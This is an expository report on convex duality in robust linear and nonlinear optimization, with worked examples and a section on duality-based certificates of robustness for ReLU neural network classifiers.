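# Convex duality in robust optimization and in certified neural network defenses

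## What is a worst-case constraint, and what is a certificate?

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems whose data isn't known exactly. The goal is to find the best decision that satisfies the constraints for every value the data might take within a stated set. Convex duality, an older theory, pairs an optimization problem with a second problem, the dual, whose feasible points bound the optimal value of the first. Used together, they often make it possible to check infinitely many requirements with a finite computation. In the late 2010s, researchers began to apply the same tools to neural networks, where the uncertain data is the network's input and the requirement is, for example, that no small change to an image should change the label the network assigns to it.

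### Constraints with uncertain data

In a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ d, the vector x holds the decisions (how much of each product a factory makes), a holds the coefficients (how much steel a unit of each product needs) and d is a limit (the steel in stock). Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, traces uncertainty in the coefficients to forecasts, measurement errors and decisions that people cannot carry out exactly. Inexact decisions count as coefficient uncertainty because making (1 + ξ)xⱼ instead of the planned xⱼ changes the constraint exactly as replacing the coefficient aⱼ with (1 + ξ)aⱼ would.

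Even tiny errors of this kind can ruin a solution. In 13 of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of test problems, Nemirovski reports that random changes of 0.01% in the uncertain data made the computed optimum violate some constraints by more than 50%. In *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a cantilever arm of elastic bars to be as stiff as possible under one given load, and scaled its compliance (the energy it stores under load, so that less is stiffer) to 1. A different force, a tenth as large, raised the compliance to more than 3,000. They then designed the arm against an ellipsoid of loads. Its compliance was 1.0024 under the original load, an increase of about a quarter of one percent, and at most 1.003 under any of the small loads. This example is favourable, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski concede in the same paper that the approach can look too conservative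 where an occasional violation does little harm.

The set of data values against which a constraint must hold is the **uncertainty set**. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, write the protected constraint as

(a + Pζ)ᵀx ≤ d for every ζ in Z,

where a now holds the nominal coefficients, ζ is a vector of perturbations, Z is the uncertainty set and the matrix P translates perturbations into changes of the coefficients. The optimization problem that results from imposing such constraints is the **robust counterpart** of the original.

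The words "for every" are where the difficulty lies. If Z is an interval, a box or a ball, it has infinitely many points, and each point contributes a constraint of its own. For a box it would be enough to check the corners, since a linear function reaches its maximum at one of them, but a box with 100 uncertain entries has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, more than 10³⁰. A ball has no corners to list. The way forward starts from the remark that a constraint holds for every ζ exactly when it holds for the worst one:

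aᵀx + max { (Pᵀx)ᵀζ : ζ in Z } ≤ d.

There is now one constraint, which contains a maximization problem. Replacing that maximization with its dual gives the finite form that the next section derives. This step is still standard. For example, *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for each of its three uncertainty sets.

Some apparent restrictions in this setup are harmless. Gorissen and colleagues show that an uncertain objective can be moved into the constraints by adding one variable, and that each constraint can be treated separately with its own uncertainty set. If a constraint is linear in the uncertain data, replacing Z by its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, doesn't change which solutions are feasible. This replacement can fail for nonlinear constraints. For example, 1 − ζ² ≤ 0 holds at ζ = −1 and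 ζ = 1 but fails at ζ = 0, which is in their convex hull.

A robust solution is guaranteed only for data in Z, and whoever chooses Z is responsible for that choice. The main alternative, stochastic optimization, uses a probability distribution over the data, which is often unknown and can make the problem much harder to solve. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared the two on a portfolio of ten risky assets. They solved 600 robust problems in a little under ten minutes, while eight instances of the exact stochastic model took about 5.2 hours. The stochastic model solved the original problem exactly and did slightly better on the historical data, but when returns were randomly perturbed by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio always did better.

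The idea dates from a four-page note by Soyster (1973), *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, which let each column of a constraint matrix range over its own convex set. Minoux (2008), in *Robust Linear Programming with Right-Hand-Side Uncertainty, Duality and Applications*, contrasts this columnwise uncertainty with the later rowwise kind. Because the columns vary independently, every coefficient in a row can take its worst value at once, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call Soyster's setting the most conservative version of the approach. Nemirovski writes that the field then ignored the idea for over two decades, until it was revived around 1997. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed the general scheme for convex problems. While writing their 1998 paper, they learned that El Ghaoui, Lebret and Oustry had been developing it too, mainly for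 semidefinite programs, in papers from 1996. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the surge of interest that followed to both groups' work and to faster computers and new interior-point algorithms, which made the resulting convex problems solvable in practice.

### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program optimizes a linear function under linear constraints. One standard form, and its dual, are

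maximize cᵀz subject to Az ≤ b,

minimize bᵀy subject to Aᵀy = c and y ≥ 0.

The dual has one variable, or multiplier, for each constraint of the original, which goes by the name of the primal. **Weak duality** is the fact that every feasible y gives an upper bound on the primal optimum. The proof takes two lines. For any feasible z and y,

cᵀz = (Aᵀy)ᵀz = yᵀ(Az), because Aᵀy = c,

yᵀ(Az) ≤ yᵀb, because y ≥ 0 and Az ≤ b.

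Using this does not require solving either problem. Any feasible y, however it was found, proves that no z can do better than bᵀy, and checking the proof takes only a little arithmetic.

**Strong duality** means that the best of these bounds equals the optimum. It holds for any linear program that is feasible and whose objective is bounded.

Both notions extend beyond linear programs. We can bound the maximum of f₀(z) subject to fᵢ(z) ≤ 0 by choosing multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and maximizing f₀(z) − Σλᵢfᵢ(z) without the constraints. The subtracted terms are zero or negative at any feasible point, so this value is at least the true optimum. This argument doesn't require convexity, so weak duality holds for nonconvex problems too. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* illustrates this with the problem of splitting n items into two groups at least cost, where the feasible set consists of 2ⁿ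 separate points and a convex dual still gives a valid bound. Strong duality generally fails without convexity.

This report uses two classes of convex problem that are broader than linear programming. A **second-order cone program** optimizes a linear function under constraints that place affine expressions in second-order cones. A second-order cone is the set of pairs (v, t) with ‖v‖₂ ≤ t. A **semidefinite program (SDP)** optimizes a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric matrices X with uᵀXu ≥ 0 for every vector u) under linear constraints. Every linear program is a second-order cone program, and every second-order cone program is an SDP. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for all three, but the computation they require rises steeply from linear programs to SDPs.

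Strong duality for conic problems needs a regularity condition. A problem is strictly feasible if some feasible point lies in the interior of the cone; the corresponding requirement for inequality constraints is called Slater's condition. By a theorem in Nemirovski's *Advances in Convex Optimization*, if either problem of a dual pair is strictly feasible and has a bounded objective, the other attains its optimum and the two optimal values are equal.

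Convexity alone does not guarantee that the best dual bound equals the optimum. *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions* (Iancu, 2025) gives the example of minimizing e⁻ˣ subject to x²/y ≤ 0, with y ≥ 1. The constraint forces x = 0, so the optimum is 1. The dual removes the constraint and adds λx²/y to the objective, with λ ≥ 0. For any such λ, letting x grow, and y grow much faster, brings the sum as close to 0 as we like. The dual's best lower bound is therefore 0, which leaves a gap of 1. Slater's condition fails because x²/y is never negative. *Conic optimization* (Farina, 2025) works through a semidefinite program with a gap of the same size.

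One more definition links duality to uncertainty sets. The **dual norm** of a vector v is the largest inner product of v with any point of the unit ball:

‖v‖∗ = max { uᵀv : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }.

The dual norm of a vector v is the answer to an inner maximization, the largest value of uᵀv over all u in the original norm's unit ball. The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, so the ℓ∞ unit ball is a box. Over that box, uᵀv is largest when each uᵢ is +1 or −1, matching the sign of vᵢ. The maximum is Σ|vᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm of v, so the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

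### Networks, margins and certificates

A **ReLU network** alternates affine maps with the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which it applies to each coordinate separately. From here on, x denotes the network's input. The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. A last affine map produces a vector f(x) with one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class and k is a rival class, the **margin** is f_y(x) − f_k(x). The network classifies x correctly when its margin against every rival is positive.

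The usual uncertainty set in this setting is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x, which contains every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image with 256 levels per colour channel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 means each value can change by up to eight levels. A **certificate** is a proof that the network makes the same prediction for every input in this ball. If x is correctly classified, this means that the margin against each rival class stays positive throughout the ball. The certificate applies only to that x and ε, and like any robust guarantee, it does not cover anything outside the uncertainty set.

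This is a worst-case constraint of the kind defined above, with the perturbation δ corresponding to ζ and the network's weights to the decision. Certification checks the constraint for fixed weights, so only the inner maximization remains. Robust training must also choose the weights.

Let the loss be the rival's score minus the score of the correct class, that is, the margin with its sign reversed. A certificate then amounts to a proof that the largest loss over the ball is below zero for every rival. Four quantities bear on it, always in the same order:

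**loss found by an attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ optimum of a relaxation ≤ value of any feasible dual point.**

An attack is a search for a harmful δ, typically by following the gradient of the loss uphill. Any δ it finds lies in the ball, which gives the first inequality. Robust optimization has a similar method, which Gorissen and colleagues describe as an "adversarial approach". It solves the problem for a short list of scenarios, looks for the scenario in which the solution most violates the constraints, adds it to the list and repeats. When the search for that scenario is a linear program, finding no violation proves that the solution is robust. A gradient attack on a network offers no such proof, because it may have missed the worst point.

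The second inequality holds because a relaxation enlarges the feasible set to make the problem easier, which cannot lower the maximum. The third holds by weak duality.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to show all four numbers. The rival's score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with each input between −ε and ε, and the correct class has the constant score 3.5ε. The rival's score is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the square at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 2ε, 2ε, 0 and 0, so the true maximum is 2ε. At (−ε/2, 0), both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there doesn't move and returns 0.

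For a crude relaxation, note that each neuron receives a number between −2ε and 2ε and therefore outputs something between 0 and 2ε. Ignore the fact that the two neurons share their inputs, and maximize h₁ + h₂ subject only to those limits. The optimum of this linear program is 4ε. In its dual, any multipliers y₁ and y₂ of at least 1 on the two upper limits are feasible, and they give the bound 2ε(y₁ + y₂). With both at 1.5, the bound is 6ε. The chain for the rival's score reads

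0 ≤ 2ε ≤ 4ε ≤ 6ε.

Subtracting 3.5ε gives losses of −3.5ε, −1.5ε, 0.5ε and 2.5ε. The network is safe because the true worst loss is negative, but neither upper bound proves it. Better multipliers could lower the 2.5ε bound only to 0.5ε, so a certificate would require a tighter relaxation.

In robust linear optimization over the standard convex sets, the inner maximization is already a linear or conic program, so it needs no relaxation, and under the conditions above the best dual point gives the exact worst case. In a ReLU network, the graph of any neuron that can be either on or off within the ball has a bend, so the set of input and output values the network can produce is not convex. If no neuron can switch, the network is affine on the ball and the dual bound is again exact. Otherwise the relaxation usually leaves a gap between the bound and the true worst case. Computing the true worst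 loss is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, for reasons explained after the linear theory.

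## How does duality make a robust linear constraint finite?

Take one uncertain constraint, and suppose that finitely many linear inequalities describe its uncertainty set:

(ā + Bζ)ᵀx ≤ b for every ζ with Dζ ≤ d.

This is the protected constraint from the previous section with a, P and d renamed ā, B and b, and d is now used to define the uncertainty set. Each row of D, with the matching entry of d, gives one inequality on ζ, so the set is a polyhedron. A box is the simplest example. We assume that the set is not empty.

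### The derivation for a polyhedron

Fix x for the moment. The nominal part āᵀx is then a constant, and the worst case adds to it the optimum of

maximize (Bᵀx)ᵀζ subject to Dζ ≤ d.

This is a linear program in ζ whose objective vector is Bᵀx. Its dual is

minimize dᵀy subject to Dᵀy = Bᵀx and y ≥ 0.

By strong duality the two optima are equal, so x satisfies the robust constraint exactly when

āᵀx + min { dᵀy : Dᵀy = Bᵀx, y ≥ 0 } ≤ b.

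The "min" is now superfluous, because, as Gorissen and colleagues point out, it is enough for the inequality to hold for one y. If some feasible y gives āᵀx + dᵀy ≤ b, the minimum is no larger and passes too. Conversely, if the minimum passes, the y that attains it is a point of the required kind, and a linear program with a finite optimum always attains it. The robust constraint is therefore equivalent to this finite system:

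**there is y ≥ 0 with Dᵀy = Bᵀx and āᵀx + dᵀy ≤ b.**

When x is allowed to vary again, the solver chooses x and y together in a single linear program. The dual step has removed the unknown ζ, which multiplied x, so x now appears only in linear terms. Unlike the dual's minimum over y, a maximum over ζ could not be dropped, because finding one ζ that satisfies the constraint doesn't prove that the others do. The feasible pairs (x, y) form a polyhedron, although *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that the worst-case constraint has no closed form and seems nonconvex.

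Weak duality implies that x is robust whenever some y satisfies the system, even if that y is not optimal for the dual. The converse, that every robust x has such a y, follows from strong duality. If the uncertainty set is unbounded in a direction that makes the worst case infinite, the dual has no feasible point, so the system correctly rejects x.

The same derivation works when the right-hand side is uncertain. If it is b + gᵀζ instead of b, moving gᵀζ to the left replaces Bᵀx with Bᵀx − g.

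### A worked example

Consider the constraint

(2 + 0.5ζ₁)x₁ + (3 + 0.5ζ₂)x₂ ≤ 12

at x = (2, 2). With no perturbation the left side is 10. Let the uncertainty set require |ζ₁| ≤ 1, |ζ₂| ≤ 1 and ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1, so that the two coefficients can't both reach their upper limits. Since Bᵀx = (1, 1), the worst case adds the largest value of ζ₁ + ζ₂, which is 1. The left side rises to 11.

The set has five inequalities, so the dual has five multipliers: y₁ and y₂ for the upper limits on ζ₁ and ζ₂, y₃ and y₄ for the lower limits, and y₅ for the joint limit. Every entry of d is 1, and the finite system is

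2x₁ + 3x₂ + y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅ ≤ 12,

y₁ − y₃ + y₅ = 0.5x₁,

y₂ − y₄ + y₅ = 0.5x₂, with all yᵢ ≥ 0.

At x = (2, 2), setting y₅ = 1 and the rest to zero satisfies both equations and gives 11, the true worst case. Setting y₁ = y₂ = 1 and the rest to zero also satisfies them but gives a looser bound of 12. This still proves that x is robust, because the limit is 12. If the limit were 11.5, the looser bound would not prove robustness, and the solver would have to find the better multipliers.

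If we remove the joint limit, the uncertainty set becomes the full box and y₅ disappears from the system. The best bound is then 12, which the left side attains at ζ = (1, 1), so x = (2, 2) satisfies the constraint with no slack.

The slightly different decision x = (2, 2.25) is robust under the joint limit but not over the full box. Its nominal left side is 10.75, and the equations require multipliers that produce 1 and 1.125. With the joint limit, y₅ = 1 and y₂ = 0.125 satisfy the equations and give 11.875. Over the full box, the worst case is 12.875, which violates the constraint. The best multipliers change with x, so y must be a variable of the program rather than a constant computed beforehand.

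### What the reformulation costs

Stanford's *Lecture 18* (2025) gives the size of the reformulated problem. If D has p rows and q columns, each robust constraint adds p variables and becomes 1 + q + p constraints: one inequality, q equations and p sign conditions. A linear program with n variables and m uncertain constraints grows to n + mp variables and m(1 + q + p) constraints.

For a box with 100 uncertain entries, duality gives 200 multipliers and 100 equations in place of more than 10³⁰ corners. The saving comes from the extra variables. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski illustrate this in *Robust Optimization* (2009) with the constraint |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, which takes 2ⁿ linear inequalities when written in x alone but only 2n + 1 with n extra variables uⱼ, namely −uⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each j and u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ 1.

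The dual reformulation can still be large even when its size grows only polynomially. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) studies sets that bound each uncertain parameter and also the difference between certain linked pairs. With n parameters, E linked pairs and m constraints, the linear form of the dual reformulation adds 2(E + n)m variables and nm constraints. For 100 parameters, 300 pairs and 50 constraints, it adds 40,000 variables and 5,000 constraints, and the paper uses the structure of the links to look for a more compact formulation. Another alternative is the scenario-adding method from the previous section. Gorissen and colleagues note that it keeps the structure of the original problem, often converges in a few rounds and could be faster than reformulation even for polyhedral sets.

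### Why each row has its own worst case

The derivation for a single constraint also applies to problems with many constraints, even when the same ζ enters several of them. Requiring all the constraints to hold for every ζ is the same as requiring each one separately to hold for every ζ. Each constraint therefore has its own inner maximization and its own vector of multipliers.

Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example x₁ ≥ ζ₁ and x₂ ≥ ζ₂, where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are demands at two depots, total demand never exceeds 1, but the planner must stock both depots before learning where the demand will fall. The robust counterpart therefore requires x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1, as it would if the demands were unrelated. The link between them matters only when some decisions can be made after the demands are known.

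A robust problem can for this reason be worse than every problem it protects against. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, minimize x₁ + x₂ over nonnegative x subject to

a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1,

where a₁ lies between 1/2 and 3/2 and a₁ + a₂ = 2. For any particular a₁ the problem has a solution with value 1: take (1, 0) if a₁ ≥ 1, and (0, 1) otherwise. The robust counterpart sets both coefficients to 1/2. Adding its two inequalities gives 1.5(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 2, which contradicts x₁ + x₂ = 1, so it has no solution at all. They also prove that this gap disappears when the rows vary independently and one bounded set contains the feasible decisions of every instance. The robust optimum then equals the optimum of the worst instance.

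In ordinary linear programming, modellers often turn an inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable s. This is risky when the data are uncertain, because the slack needed to balance the equation depends on ζ, but the robust counterpart requires one value of s for all ζ. Ben-Tal and colleagues give a small system in which x = (1, 1) is robust against perturbations of size up to 1/3, but adding a slack variable leaves no robust solution for perturbations of any positive size. The multipliers y don't cause this problem, because for each x a single y bounds the worst case over the whole uncertainty set.

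### Sets described by cones

Ellipsoids have curved boundaries, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes them. The same derivation works if membership in a cone replaces the inequalities. Let K be a closed convex cone that has a nonempty interior and contains no line, and let the uncertainty set be all ζ with d − Dζ in K. If K is the set of nonnegative vectors, this is the polyhedron Dζ ≤ d again.

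The multipliers now come from the **dual cone** K∗, which contains every y with yᵀz ≥ 0 for all z in K. Take any y in K∗ with Dᵀy = Bᵀx. For each ζ in the uncertainty set,

0 ≤ yᵀ(d − Dζ) = dᵀy − (Bᵀx)ᵀζ,

so dᵀy is at least as large as anything the perturbation can add. This is weak duality, and it holds for any such cone. By the conic duality theorem from the previous section, strict feasibility (here, a ζ for which d − Dζ lies in the interior of K) makes the bound exact whenever the worst case is finite. The dual also attains its minimum, so the "min" can go as before. The robust constraint becomes

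**there is y in K∗ with Dᵀy = Bᵀx and āᵀx + dᵀy ≤ b.**

Ben-Tal and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the description of the set may use auxiliary variables. They require strict feasibility only for non-polyhedral cones.

A two-dimensional example shows why the condition is needed. Let the uncertainty set contain all (ζ₁, ζ₂) with √(ζ₁² + ζ₂²) ≤ ζ₁. This forces ζ₂ = 0 and ζ₁ ≥ 0, so the constraint ζ₂x ≤ 1 holds for every number x. The second-order cone is its own dual, and the dual conditions reduce to √(t² + x²) ≤ t for some t, which only x = 0 satisfies. The finite system therefore rejects every nonzero x, even though all of them are robust. The reformulation fails because, in this description of the set, no point of the set gives an interior point of the cone. Describing the same set by the linear inequalities ζ₁ ≥ 0, ζ₂ ≤ 0 and −ζ₂ ≤ 0 makes the reformulation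 exact. Even with the first description, the finite system never accepts a decision that violates the constraint.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

For a ball in some norm, ‖ζ‖ ≤ ρ, the cone is the set of pairs (v, t) with ‖v‖ ≤ t, and its dual cone is the same set with the dual norm. Strict feasibility holds at ζ = 0 if ρ is positive. The equation Dᵀy = Bᵀx fixes the first part of y to Bᵀx, and the best choice for the second part is ‖Bᵀx‖∗. The whole system shrinks to

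āᵀx + ρ‖Bᵀx‖∗ ≤ b.

A box is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, so it adds an ℓ1 term, which can be written linearly using the extra variables uⱼ above. An ellipsoid is an affine image of a Euclidean ball, and ā and B can absorb the affine map. It adds the Euclidean length of Bᵀx, which gives a second-order cone constraint. The budget set, which Bertsimas and colleagues trace to Bertsimas and Sim, limits how many coefficients may deviate. A common convex version adds an ℓ1 limit Γ to the box, and its dual splits Bᵀx into two parts, one for the box and one for the ℓ1 limit. The table applies these forms to the example with limit 12.

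| Uncertainty set | Robust counterpart | Class | Left side at x = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box: ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 1 | āᵀx + ‖Bᵀx‖₁ ≤ b | linear | 12 |
| Euclidean ball: ‖ζ‖₂ ≤ 1 | āᵀx + ‖Bᵀx‖₂ ≤ b | second-order cone | 11.41 |
| Budget: ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 1, ‖ζ‖₁ ≤ Γ | āᵀx + ‖z‖₁ + Γ‖w‖∞ ≤ b, with z + w = Bᵀx | linear | 11.5 for Γ = 1.5 |
| Polyhedron: Dζ ≤ d | āᵀx + dᵀy ≤ b, with Dᵀy = Bᵀx, y ≥ 0 | linear | 11 with the joint limit |

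The unit ball gives a smaller value because it lies inside the box. Using balls also has a statistical justification. If the perturbations are independent, have mean zero and stay between −1 and 1, Ben-Tal and colleagues show that a decision protected against the ball of radius Ω violates the constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). This bound is one in a million when Ω is about 5.26. Suppose that 100 perturbations each change the left side by up to 1. Protecting against the whole box requires a margin of 100, while protecting against the ball of this radius requires 5.26 × √100, or about 53. The smaller margin relies on the perturbations being independent, so the box is the safer choice when that is in doubt.

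Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, compared box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the response stays between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and is as small as possible in a range of unwanted ones. The nominal design reduced the unwanted response to 0.018, but when they randomly perturbed its weights by up to 0.1%, that response rose to between 97 and 536, which made the design useless. The box design achieved 0.110 and the ellipsoidal design 0.065, and errors of 0.1% barely changed either value. With errors of up to 2%, twenty times the planned level, the ellipsoidal design exceeded its limits on the wanted response by at most 0.009, and the box design still met them.

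### The tractability theorem

The 2002 survey also states the general theorem for uncertain linear programs whose data range over an affine image of a bounded set. If linear inequalities describe that set, the robust counterpart is equivalent to a linear program. Second-order cone constraints give a second-order cone program, and linear matrix inequalities (constraints that require a matrix depending affinely on ζ to be positive semidefinite) give a semidefinite program. The last two cases also need strict feasibility. In all three cases, the size of the new problem is polynomial in the size of the original data and the description of the set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove the theorem by applying the derivation above to each row with its own multipliers.

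Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's earlier paper on uncertain linear programs treated intersections of ellipsoids, which lead to second-order cone programs. They also stated a broader "Tractability Principle" for convex uncertainty sets. To solve the robust counterpart efficiently, it is basically enough to have an efficient routine that decides whether a point belongs to the set and, if not, returns a hyperplane separating the two. They call this a principle because a theorem would need further technical assumptions. They also warn that tractability in theory is not the same as efficient solution in practice, which is why they prefer sets that lead to a standard class of problem.

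The reformulation still holds when decisions must be integers, because it applies to each x separately. But the result is then a mixed-integer program, for which no efficient general method is known. The theorem also requires the constraint to be linear in the data. Without that, the robust counterpart can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is a box.

### The NETLIB study

The best-known evidence of how much data uncertainty matters in practice comes from NETLIB, the library of test problems mentioned earlier. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as −15.79081 and 717.562256. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that numbers like these must come from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits. They treat only one weight, which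 equals exactly 1, as certain.

They then let every uncertain weight be wrong by up to 0.1% and checked the solution reported by the commercial solver CPLEX. In the worst case, the left side fell short of its requirement by more than 104.9, about 450% of the right-hand side. The ℓ1 formula explains this shortfall. At the reported solution, the term with the certain weight contributes about 104,958, and the uncertain terms, all negative, contribute about −104,935. These amounts nearly cancel, leaving the 23.4 that satisfies the constraint. An error of 0.1% in the uncertain terms can lower the left side by about 104.9, several times that remainder.

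This worst case requires every error to be in the harmful direction, so they also drew 1,000 random sets of errors, uniform within 0.1%. The solution violated the constraint in half of the draws, and the shortfall exceeded 150% of the right-hand side in 18% of all draws.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, ran the study behind the earlier figure of 13 failures among 90 problems. They treated all coefficients in equations as certain, along with inequality coefficients that are simple fractions with a denominator of at most 100, and perturbed the rest by a random 0.01%. The violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 problems and was largest in PILOT4, at 210,000%. That violation must be in a constraint other than 372, because a 0.01% error can change constraint 372 by only about 45% of its right-hand side.

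Protecting the problems against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%, and box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets gave similar results. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had suggested in their 1998 paper that this happens because applied problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. An ordinary solver returns a point on the edge of that set, where a small change in the data can make it infeasible. Solving the robust counterpart gives a point further inside, where the objective value is only slightly worse.

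The study is limited because its uncertain coefficients were guessed from how the numbers look, and because it exempted the equations. Robust optimization handles equations badly, since a fixed decision can rarely satisfy an equation whose coefficients vary. Larger errors can also cost more. In another example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, a company makes drugs from two raw materials, whose content of the active agent may vary by 0.5% in the first and 2% in the second. The nominal plan buys only the second material and has a projected profit of $8,820, but if the content turns out 2% low, the company must cut production and earns $6,929. The robust plan buys only the first material and guarantees $8,295, about 6% less than the nominal plan's projected profit.

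## Which nonlinear constraints keep an exact finite form?

The linear derivation works because the worst case over the data is a linear program. For a constraint f(a, x) ≤ 0, with the uncertain data a in a convex set U, the inner problem is to maximize f(a, x) over a in U. If f is concave in a, this is a convex problem, because maximizing a concave function is equivalent to minimizing a convex one. Strong duality then holds under a regularity condition, and the dual can replace the maximization as before. This step works however f depends on the decision x.

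If f is instead convex in a, it reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. Checking every corner gives an exact finite form, but often an enormous one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) call this case "concave uncertainty" because they write constraints as F ≥ 0 instead of f ≤ 0. Linear functions are both concave and convex, so linear constraints can be handled either by checking corners or by duality.

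### Separating the set from the constraint

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, treat the concave case with Fenchel duality, a form of convex duality that bounds a function by affine functions. Write the data as a = ā + Bζ, where ζ ranges over a closed, bounded convex set Z. The method needs two functions:

σ(w) = max { wᵀζ : ζ in Z },

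f∗(v, x) = inf { aᵀv − f(a, x) : all a }.

The first is the **support function** of the uncertainty set. For the unit ball of a norm, it is the dual norm. The second is the **concave conjugate** of the constraint function, taken in a with x fixed. The theorem is that x satisfies the robust constraint exactly when

**there is v with āᵀv + σ(Bᵀv) − f∗(v, x) ≤ 0.**

Any x that satisfies the condition is robust. By the definition of f∗, every a satisfies f(a, x) ≤ aᵀv − f∗(v, x), so each v gives an affine function of a that bounds f from above. The left side of the condition is the maximum of that function over the uncertainty set, so if it is at most zero, f is at most zero throughout the set. This argument does not use concavity, so it holds even when f is not concave, as Ben-Tal and colleagues point out. The converse needs concavity, which ensures that one of these affine functions has the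 same maximum over the set as f. It also needs a regularity condition: 0 must lie in the relative interior of Z, and ā in the relative interior of the region where f is finite.

When f(a, x) = aᵀx − b, the conjugate is finite only at v = x, where it equals b, so the condition becomes the linear counterpart from the previous section. If f is convex in x as well as concave in a, the condition is jointly convex in x and v.

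For a nonlinear case, take the constraint

x₁a − ½x₂a² ≤ b for every a between −1 and 1, with x₂ > 0.

Here ā = 0 and σ(v) = |v|. Minimizing va − x₁a + ½x₂a² + b over a gives f∗ = b − (v − x₁)²/(2x₂), so the robust constraint is equivalent to

there is v with |v| + (v − x₁)²/(2x₂) ≤ b,

which a solver can handle as a second-order cone constraint. At x = (1, 2), the original left side is a − a². Its worst value is 1/4, at a = 1/2, and v = 0 gives the same 1/4. The ends of the interval give only 0 and −2, so checking the corners would miss the worst case. At x = (3, 2), the worst case moves to the end a = 1 and equals 2. The best multiplier is then v = 1, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.

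σ depends only on the uncertainty set and f∗ only on the constraint, so a modeller can change one without recomputing the other. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, use this separation for data such as prices and power demand, which cannot be negative. A large ellipsoid around positive data can contain a vector whose entries are all negative, and then no x ≥ 0 can guarantee aᵀx ≥ b for a positive b. Their set measures each entry's deviation from its nominal value by t − ln t − 1, where t is the ratio of the entry to that value. This grows without limit as t falls to zero, so the data stay positive however large the set is.

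Some familiar constraints are concave in the uncertain data. The variance of a random return, for example, is a concave function of the probabilities of its outcomes, so the theorem applies to a limit on variance when those probabilities are uncertain. Ben-Tal and colleagues derive a form of this constraint that is convex once one scalar is fixed, and the solver can search over that scalar.

Robustness can make a nonconvex constraint convex. With the nominal value a = −0.5, the constraint ax² ≤ b is nonconvex for negative b. If a may vary by up to 1, the robust version is 0.5x² ≤ b, which is convex but has no solution for negative b.

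### Primal worst equals dual best

Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, show that in the dual of a robust problem, the decision maker may choose the most favourable data in the uncertainty set. This dual therefore differs from the robust counterpart of the original dual, which guards against the least favourable data.

Suppose a manufacturer has 12 tonnes of steel and earns 6 per unit of a product, and each unit needs a tonnes, where a is between 2 and 3. The robust plan uses the worst case, a = 3, so the manufacturer makes 4 units and earns 24. In the dual problem, a merchant wants to buy the steel as cheaply as possible at a price y per tonne. The merchant must pay at least 6 for the steel needed to make one unit, so ay ≥ 6. If the merchant may also choose a, the best choice is 3, which lowers the price to 2 per tonne and the total payment to 24. At a = 2, the manufacturer's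 earnings and the merchant's payment would both be 36.

For linear programs with inequality constraints, nonnegative variables and separate data for each constraint, this holds for any closed and bounded uncertainty sets. Beck and Ben-Tal then extend it to minimization problems that are convex in x. Let L be the objective plus the constraint functions, each weighted by its multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The two dual values are

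dual of the robust problem: max over λ, min over x, max over data of L,

dual with the best data: max over λ, max over data, min over x of L.

The second value is never larger than the first, because whoever chooses x last can respond to the data. If the functions are concave in the data and the uncertainty sets are convex and compact, the two values are equal by a minimax theorem. When the robust problem also satisfies Slater's condition and is bounded below, both values equal its optimal value. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) extends the principle to problems in which the probability distribution of the data is itself uncertain.

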